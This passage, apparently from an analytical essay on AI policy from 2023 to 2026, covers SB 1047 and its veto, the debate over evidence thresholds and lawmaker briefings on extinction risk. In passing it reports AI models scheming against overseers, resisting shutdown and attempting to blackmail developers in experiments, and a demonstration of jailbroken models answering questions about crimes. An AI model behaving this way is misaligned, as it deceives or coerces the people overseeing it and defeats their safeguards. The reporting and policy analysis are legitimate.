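No test in 2023 could have confirmed or refuted Bourgon's forecast. This is a difficulty for both sides, since waiting for direct evidence of such a danger might mean waiting too long. But a senator who doubted the forecast could still have supported some of his proposals, such as a registry of advanced AI chips or more public research on testing models.

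British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had proposed an international meeting on AI safety by July, and it took place at Bletchley Park in November. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. Again, the participants had to rely mainly on expert judgement about where frontier models were heading. The organisers said they did not mean to play down present harms, which they thought existing international and national bodies could handle better.

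### The charge of distraction

Critics still worried that talk of future AI catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms. The worry was plausible, because legislators have limited time and take cues from one another about what deserves it. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that work on present concerns, such as military misuse, would also help prevent later disasters. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

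Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether fear of an AI catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. They ran online experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and these present harms remained their greater worry.

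This is good evidence against the idea that people can hold only one fear about AI at a time, but it is less informative about legislatures. A member of the public can take on a new worry without dropping another, but a committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend that day on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the effects on funding, political agendas and regulation as still open. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considered whether the warnings had shifted politicians' focus and judged the distraction claim largely unsupported.

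The legislative record of 2023 is mostly consistent with this. Hatz and colleagues note that AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191, of which 14 became law, and many of the new laws dealt with present uses such as policing, profiling and faked political advertisements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as safety. The Bletchley agenda is the critics' best example. Still, nobody can know how many more laws on present harms legislators would have passed without the extinction warnings.

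### Into 2024

By the next Yale summit, in June 2024, the organisers were no longer emphasising the risk of extinction. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) described practical uses, many of them in traditional industries. The executives were still interested in regulation. Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation* reported that an overwhelming number wanted to reconsider how society governs AI and the internet, though they had not settled on who should do it. The organisers' choice of emphasis is weak evidence of what their guests believed, so the fear of 2023 may have faded or may just have been reported less.

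The survey of local officials ends in 2023, so it can't show whether their pessimism lasted. Alarm in Congress had led to many bills but little agreement. When Hatz and colleagues published their results in January 2025, the US still had no comprehensive AI law.

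## The dispute over how much evidence to wait for, 2024 to 2025

Congress had still not agreed on an AI law when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent the kind of catastrophe that senators had discussed in 2023. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February 2024. No AI system had yet caused such harm, so Governor Gavin Newsom, who had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill, had to decide whether a government should regulate a danger before it appears.

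### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists the "critical harms" that developers had to guard against. These include mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage. They also include harm on the same scale by an AI system acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

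Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer's tests addressed the possibility that the model could help create another powerful model in a dangerous way. This requirement was an early attempt to legislate on self-improving AI. It covered any degree of involvement by the model, from assistance to a closed loop, but only required developers to describe a test.

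Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

Wiener weakened the bill in August after advice from industry. The state could no longer fine a company for careless safety practices unless they had caused harm or an imminent threat, a change that Anthropic had requested, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024). It could still ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm occurred. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

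### The arguments put to Newsom

Three of the scientists who had signed the 2023 extinction statement urged Newsom to support the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, since companies would assess their own risks and need no licence. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said they were probable and serious enough to make safety testing necessary. They thought AI agents would add to the risks. Their letter contained no measurements, so Newsom had to rely mainly on their standing.

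Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed the bill. She wrote to Wiener that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties, while discrimination and misinformation were already hurting Californians. She added that nobody had developed standard tests to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm. She feared that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they were liable for what others did with them. In a later letter, she told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit", as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reported. A joint letter that the trade association NetChoice published (2024) went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical".

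The companies disagreed about the bill. ThePrint reported that OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead and that Google and Meta had expressed concerns to Wiener. In July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill without changes. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Anthropic would have had to obey the law, so its qualified support is more informative than praise from a company the bill did not cover. But the amendments it had won also made the bill easier for it to support.

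Newsom could check many of the claims he heard without technical knowledge, because they concerned the wording of the bill. Brookings found that opponents had described it as requiring developers to guarantee the safety of every possible use. An earlier draft had asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Opponents also warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but the bill's provision was for perjury, which requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false. Wiener had removed both the reasonable assurance requirement and the perjury provision by August.

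Thad Kousser, a political scientist, told KQED's *California Blinks* that he, like many people in Sacramento, lacked the technical capacity to predict the bill's effects. He said a veto may have seemed the safer step because so many people in the industry were calling the bill dangerous.

### The veto

Newsom had hinted at his reasoning at a technology conference on 17 September, when he said he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He also worried that signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly damage California's competitiveness.

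Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted any solution to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

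Only the last of these is a reason to wait for evidence. If small models could also cause catastrophes, a broader law would make more sense than no law. Newsom offered no more evidence that small models could cause catastrophes than the bill's supporters had offered for large ones.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and his word "trajectory" suggests that he might have accepted evidence of where AI's capabilities were heading, before any harm. NetChoice had complained in its letter that there were no real-world cases of mass casualties, which is a much stricter standard. But Newsom never specified what finding would be enough, so Wiener could not tell when to try again.

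The message shows Newsom's public position, but his beliefs are harder to infer. He signed 17 other AI bills that year, which suggests he did not simply oppose regulation. KQED noted that some people wondered whether a politician with national ambitions would want to make enemies in the AI industry.

### The case for waiting

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), made the most developed argument against basing policy on forecasts of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and that a probability alone is not a reason. Insurers can justify their estimates with records of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid from physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Forecasters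 of human extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so they have to rely on personal judgement.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

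A forecaster's track record can't show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. Someone who predicts elections well could therefore overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand without anyone noticing from their record.

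Leaders may also misread the figures. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also gives a positive reason to wait. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly help to show whether AI systems might catastrophically pursue aims that nobody intended. A government that restricts AI before then may accept the drawbacks of restriction to prevent something that could never have happened.

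Wrong rules also do harm. In July Anthropic warned that the state might misjudge which precautions work and lock the industry into poor ones. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. Courts and officials eventually rolled back those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a single line of defence.

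One reader replied beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can put a reliable figure on the danger, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The essay places the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

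### The case against a high bar

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a government that waits for strong evidence may never get it, because much of the evidence belongs to companies that have a stake in the outcome. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's new chatbot sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could learn little from the incident.

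Companies also influence what academics study. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, and most computer science professors in one analysis had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Even honest researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. A record without disasters can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

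Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three anonymous quotations, from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a critic of climate action in 1990 and a letter to Newsom from Lofgren and others, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking but proves little, because researchers had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking killed people, and nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. Lofgren also had some evidence for her view of open models, since her letter to Wiener cites a federal review that recommended monitoring them for the time being instead of restricting them.

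More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient limits what a company can sell, while a labeling rule only makes it disclose what is in the product. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay bans, but think it is a reason to hurry with disclosure rules, because those rules produce evidence and do much less harm than bans if the danger turns out to be small.

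They defend size thresholds like California's on similar grounds. Training cost is a poor guide to danger, but it may be the only workable one until governments can test the models themselves. If the threshold is wrong, some companies will have to fill in unnecessary forms. This answers Newsom's objection for SB 1047's protocols, audits and incident reports. It is a weaker defence of the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, because a mistake there could keep a useful product off the market.

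### Policy that produces its own evidence

In July 2025 twenty scholars proposed a middle course in the journal *Science*, in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The group included people from different sides of the earlier dispute, among them Narayanan and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Five of the scholars, including Li, had also contributed to an earlier article on evidence-based policy, which Casper and colleagues had criticised because these five had not disclosed their ties to industry.

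The scholars' main idea is that governments should use policy to produce evidence faster, as Rishi Bommasani explains in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). Governments could push companies to disclose how they reduce risks, and give them incentives to let outsiders test models before release. Companies would publish the results along with how much time and access the testers had, since finding no problems in two days means less than finding none in two months. Outside researchers who test models in good faith would get legal protection. Governments would also fund expert panels to sort through the findings, because ministers can't read thousands of papers.

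Bommasani acknowledges that people have used the demand for evidence to block regulation. He also notes that fields accept different kinds of evidence. Health officials may want randomised trials, while economic officials act on forecasts. The proposal leaves open which standard should apply to a danger nobody has seen, so two governments could collect the same evidence and still disagree about whether to act.

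A law meant to gather evidence can end up gathering less than it could. SB 1047 would have made companies report a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. In September 2025, California adopted a narrower law, SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. This reduces companies' paperwork, but it also excludes some near misses, which are among the best sources of warning about disasters that have not yet happened.

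### A sum on acting or waiting

A calculation with invented numbers can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real and that, if it is, it will do 1,000 units of harm. A rule would prevent a fifth of that harm, or 200 units, but impose a burden of 6 units. The expected net benefit of acting now is then 0.05 × 200 − 6 = 4 units.

The government could instead wait for a test that settles whether the danger is real, and adopt the rule only if it is. It would avoid adopting a useless rule in the other 95% of cases. But acting later might not work. If q is the chance that it does, waiting is worth 0.05 × (200 − 6) × q, or 9.7q. Waiting is better than acting now only if q is above about 0.41.

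If the government is sure to have time to make a rule later, waiting is worth 9.7, far more than acting now. If a later rule has only a one-in-five chance of working, waiting is worth about 1.9, less than acting now. Two people who agree on the probability, the harm and the cost of the rule can therefore still disagree about whether to wait, if they differ on the chance that a later rule would work.

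The answer also depends heavily on the probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect:

| Chance that the danger is real | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4 | 1.94q | always |
| 5% | 4 | 9.7q | q is above 0.41 |
| 10% | 14 | 19.4q | q is above 0.72 |

The rule's cost matters too. At a 5% probability, a rule with the same benefit that cost only 2 units would be worth 8 if adopted now, and waiting would be better only if q were above about 0.81. This is why Casper and colleagues want low-cost disclosure rules soon, though they accept that bans may have to wait.

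### Why the dispute turns on speed

The value of q depends on whether a government can act between a clear warning and the danger itself. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its annual audits would not have started until January 2026, 23 months later. Suppose that at the present pace of research a warning would come two years before the danger. Audits that took as long to start as SB 1047's would begin one month before the danger. If AI doubled the pace of research, the warning would come only one year before the danger, and the audits would begin eleven months too late.

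Self-improving AI could lower q in this way without a closed loop, even if it only assists researchers, as long as it speeds up the work as a whole. A closed loop could lower q much further if it removed the delays that human researchers cause. A California State Assembly analysis quotes a warning that waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI's capabilities leap suddenly. The same tools might also help researchers find faults and build defences sooner, but they would not make a legislature vote any earlier.

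Narayanan and Kapoor expect more time, arguing that AI's economic effects arrive slowly because companies have to build products and reorganise their work around them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that advanced AI will spread quickly once it exists. In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same seems true of a developer that uses AI to build better AI, since nobody outside the company has to adopt anything first. Slow adoption in offices and hospitals is therefore weak evidence that q is high for this danger.

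Fast progress can also be a reason to wait. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the "key dilemma" of AI regulation is that fast progress makes rules urgent but also means the best precautions keep changing. An early rule may therefore do less good than expected. If the rule in the example removed only a tenth of the harm, acting now would be worth −1, and the government would do better to wait even if q were low.

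### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats 5% as if somebody had measured it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a six-sided die to explain the problem. Suppose you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might guess that the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But you have firm evidence of a star on only one of the six faces, and as many as four could have one. A single probability doesn't show whether you have seen every face or are guessing about half of them. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

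The calculation also assumes that the test gives a definite answer. A real test could miss the danger, leaving a government that trusted it worse off than calculated. The calculation leaves out the knowledge a rule might produce and the option of repealing the rule if the danger turns out not to be real. A disclosure rule might be worth adopting mainly because it makes a better test possible.

Some objections to acting early do not fit into the calculation. The 6 units of harm from acting early might fall mostly on people who publish open models, while everyone shares the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that governments must justify restrictions has no obvious value in units of harm. If the harm were human extinction, some people would consider it so bad that even a tiny probability of it outweighed any harm from acting early. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's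 argument for believing in God.

### Rules that wait for a capability

Legislators can partly avoid choosing between acting and waiting by passing a conditional rule, which takes effect only when a model shows a specified capability. Developers would know their obligations in advance, and the government would not have to start drafting a law after the capability appeared. Several companies had already adopted similar policies for themselves. As Anthropic described them in July 2024, the companies test each new generation of models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

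In the example, suppose the conditional rule needs testing that costs 1 unit, and that the tests detect a real danger in time with probability d. The rule is then worth 9.7d − 1. If the tests detect the danger nine times in ten, the rule is worth about 7.7, nearly twice the value of acting now. If they detect it less than about 52% of the time, acting now is better. False alarms would also lower the rule's value, because companies would bear its cost when there was no danger.

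Conditional rules depend on measurement, which Lofgren had identified as the weak point in SB 1047. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy, but Anthropic reported finding many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests of whether AI is harmless mostly measured its general capability. Developers also have a reason to conclude that their model is just below the threshold, so a conditional law would need independent evaluations.

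Legislators face a trade-off in choosing the trigger. The amount of computing behind a model is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do, as Newsom complained. A capability such as automating AI research is much closer to what worries people, but there is no agreed point at which assistance becomes automation. The "precursor" traits in the 2026 ban bill raised the same difficulty. An exam score is easy to measure and seems relevant, but it can mislead. In one example described by Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters were asked when machines would match human intelligence, which the organisers defined by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast of 96% by 2040, but thought the definition was so diluted that the answer meant little for policy.

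## Briefings, demonstrations and party: lawmakers from 2024 to spring 2026

In September 2024, while Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a small nonprofit called ControlAI, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians about the risk of human extinction from AI. Its campaign is the best-documented attempt to change lawmakers' minds about AI, although most of the documents come from the campaigners and people close to them.

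### Inside a briefing

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains how she ran the meetings, which lasted about 45 minutes. She is an economist by training and leads the group's work in Parliament. She opened with the 2023 extinction statement and showed the lawmaker that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed it, so the claim that AI might kill everyone did not depend on her. If she had simply made the claim herself, the lawmaker would have asked her to prove it, and she felt she lacked the authority.

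She then explained that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a modern AI system learns from huge amounts of data, and its developers can't directly see why it behaves as it does. She described AI agents, and an experiment by the safety lab Apollo Research in which frontier models schemed against the people overseeing them. She pointed out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to show that their products are safe first. She also brought press cuttings and cited a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Finally, she asked the lawmaker to sign a public statement.

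Most lawmakers needed a basic introduction to AI. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with it, mainly from occasionally using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes" and that the recipes weren't very good. MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituency work, and some members of the House of Lords had none.

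A later post, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that lawmakers were most surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. Their misunderstanding matters for policy because, if engineers had written the behaviour into the software, a law could order them to remove it.

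Some lawmakers objected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. Another interrupted to ask what one parliamentarian could do about any of this, and in later meetings García Martínez raised practical steps sooner.

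Lawmakers probably left knowing more about AI. But a campaigner had chosen all the material, and a list of signatories doesn't show how many eminent researchers declined to sign.

### What the signatories agreed to

The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, such as systems for medicine, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

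A lawmaker could sign the statement without thinking extinction is likely, because the first paragraph only reports what others have said. The second makes a strong claim about superintelligence but gives no date or probability for its arrival. The third would appeal to anyone who wanted to hold ministers to their promise. ControlAI's aim is a ban on superintelligence, but the statement doesn't call for one. García Martínez writes that she and her colleagues were able to focus more directly on a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the issue.

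### How support grew

Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. García Martínez says support then rose steadily to about 40 or 50 as she gave more briefings. After that it grew faster, because supporters introduced their colleagues and lawmakers found it easier to join a list that included people they trusted.

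Later signatories ran less risk of looking foolish than early ones because they had company, including former defence and AI ministers (Digital Watch, *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*). Busy lawmakers may also have taken a colleague's signature as a cue, much as members of the US legislature Zelizer studied followed their officemates. A colleague's signature is a sensible guide to the political risk of signing, but it adds little evidence about AI. The list may therefore represent far fewer independent judgements than it has names.

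Constituents played a smaller part. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers, which brought in an estimated five to ten supporters.

The campaign published enough figures to show roughly how support changed over time:

| Date | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 0 |
| Mid-May 2025 | about 25, or one in three of just over 70 lawmakers briefed |
| December 2025 | more than 100 |
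| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| 30 July 2026 | more than 125 |

The list grew by about 11 names a month between May and December 2025, which fits the claim that support sped up. It then grew by at most five a month until May 2026. Nearly three months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125". Signatures had already slowed when García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", though that may have been true of debates and parliamentary questions. The most receptive lawmakers may already have signed, or the staff may have moved on to legislation.

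The share of briefed lawmakers who signed also rose. By May 2026 it was about 48.5% for the whole campaign, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. This figure excludes anyone who supported the campaign before the meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. If each was with one lawmaker who had not yet signed, about 78 signed after a briefing and the other 47 signed without one. On the same assumption, roughly six in ten of the lawmakers briefed after May 2025 signed, up from one in three. The rise could be due to a growing list of colleagues who had signed, a better presentation, or supporters mostly introducing people who already agreed with them.

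### How much of this was persuasion

The 48.5% figure can't show how many lawmakers the briefings persuaded, because lawmakers chose whether to accept a meeting. Those already worried about AI were probably more likely to accept, so nearly half might have signed when asked even if the briefing had taught them nothing.

Nobody tested this with a randomized comparison, though ControlAI could have done so with little extra effort. It was trying to reach as many lawmakers as possible, so it could have invited them in random order. A few months later, it could have compared signatures among everyone in the first group, including those who declined to meet, with signatures among those not yet invited.

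The figures also come from the campaign, and lgonza and the co-author are not independent of it. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism, but they also recommend giving ControlAI more money.

lgonza's assessment compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, had recruited about 87 a year, and the climate campaign Zero Hour about 45. The assessment measures ControlAI's rate from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024. Counting from September lowers the rate to about 75 a year, which is still high for a team of roughly three but below that of the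 People's Pledge.

The assessment acknowledges that some signatories might have reached the same view on their own, but it credits ControlAI as the major contributor on the grounds that parliamentarians had spoken so strongly about extinction only in the UK. Events in Washington weaken this argument. Members of Congress were publicly discussing superintelligence as a threat to humanity's existence in June 2025, and ControlAI's US briefings seem to have started later that summer. Media coverage, other campaigners and the technology itself could also have led British parliamentarians to this view.

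A signature is also a public position, and people can sign for different reasons. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords and a leading supporter, told Ahmed that she wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. She also wanted serious investment in Britain's own AI industry, because the country relied on American and Chinese models. A colleague could share the second aim without giving much thought to extinction.

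Some supporters did more than sign. Superintelligence came up in two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel later introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. Speaking in a debate or sponsoring an amendment is stronger evidence of commitment than signing, but it is little evidence of how committed the rest of the 125 are.

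### Who was meeting the ministers

ControlAI mostly met backbenchers and peers, while AI companies had much better access to the government. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, official records show at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies. lgonza's assessment found about one such meeting for ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry had around five meetings a week and outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1.

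The true gap could be larger or smaller, since the records leave out informal contacts and meetings with MPs and special advisers. They also don't show what anyone said. A company might have come to discuss electricity for a data centre, and meeting businesses is part of a minister's job. But ministers probably heard far more about AI's benefits and the needs of its developers than about reasons to restrict them. Several lawmakers and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits, and that a briefing on the risks was a refreshing change.

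Ministers learned about loss of control despite industry's access to them. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for AI, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". His public acceptance of the danger did not lead to the law that ControlAI wanted. When more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules that December, the government maintained that existing rules were sufficient. Kyle may have believed the warning but thought that new laws would do more harm than good, or the government may have worried about investment.

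### Should a campaigner start with extinction?

ControlAI's success supports the view that campaigners should state their worst fears openly. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, and that they will take the danger more seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that policy has to be based on the real situation and not on "safe-seeming messaging". If superintelligence could kill everyone, a politician who has heard only about unfair hiring software may support rules that would do nothing to prevent that.

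Critics reply that warnings about extinction don't move people to act. *From catastrophic to concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential change. A story in which everyone dies also leaves the listener with nobody to protect.

A British trial gives this view some support. The research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026). On an index that ranks the harms against one another, environmental damage scored highest, at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored lowest, at 14. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

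The two sides are mostly talking about different audiences. A member of the public who reads about extinction can do little except worry or sign a petition, whereas a parliamentarian can question a minister. ControlAI's lawmakers also had 45 minutes with someone who could answer their objections. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* concedes that the extinction message worked with parliamentarians and objects only to using it to build public pressure. But nobody has tested the message properly on lawmakers either. ControlAI gave all of them much the same opening, so half or more might also have signed if they had heard about something else first.

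### Two days of worry in Congress

On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a report in the newsletter Transformer, quotes members of both parties. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the US, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

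Other questions were more specific. The Republican Neal Dunn raised an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail its developers. Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, asked about the automation of AI research. In July 2026 he and the Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored a bill to let the government order dangerous AI models shut down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Moran's continued work on AI suggests that his interest in 2025 was real.

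Most of the questions are weaker evidence of belief because staff often draft them. Johnson was guessing at how his colleagues felt. The newsletter's writer recalled a similar burst of attention in spring 2023 and hoped this one would last. At the time of the hearing, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the writer thought hard to reconcile with the mood there.

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives, academics and policy experts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), an account on the member's website, describes a wide range of concerns among the lawmakers. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, also a Republican, marvelled at an automated factory and asked how congressional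 districts could attract AI firms. Democrats raised AI's energy use, its role in the war with Iran and federal workers who might be typing sensitive data into chatbots.

John McGuire, also a Republican, feared that a military AI might refuse to carry out a lethal action on moral grounds. McGuire and Crane both worried about machines that people can't command, but they might want opposite remedies. A developer could ease McGuire's fear by making a model more obedient, but that would also make it more dangerous in the wrong hands.

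Crane got one direct answer in the published account, from Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank. Atkinson said he didn't think AI was "going to kill us", but that the government should seriously fund safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Crane could not tell from this how confident Atkinson was or what he based his view on. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted Congress more than he doubted the experts, and had no faith that it would put common-sense safeguards in place.

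### A demonstration without safeguards

Six days later, researchers funded by the Department of Homeland Security gave House members a closed-door demonstration of models with their safeguards removed. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reports that members could put their own questions to the models. Models that still had safeguards refused to help with violent crimes, but the altered ones answered. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, got a reply in under three seconds to a question about a serious crime.

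A single demonstration can prove that a model's safeguards can be removed, so any member who had thought they were permanent had good reason to change their mind. Members chose their own questions, which made it harder for the presenters to rely on a rehearsed success. Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, noted that most of the tools were easy to obtain, which is another reason to take the finding seriously.

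The session was less informative about how dangerous the models were. A fluent answer about a weapon may be wrong, and few members could have spotted the errors. To measure the added danger, researchers would need specialists to check the answers, and would have to compare what people can plan with the model against what they can plan with a search engine. The presenters hid the models' names, so members couldn't tell whether they were seeing frontier models or weaker ones. A few alarming replies also couldn't show how often terrorists use such tools, although the committee's announcement described a growing trend.

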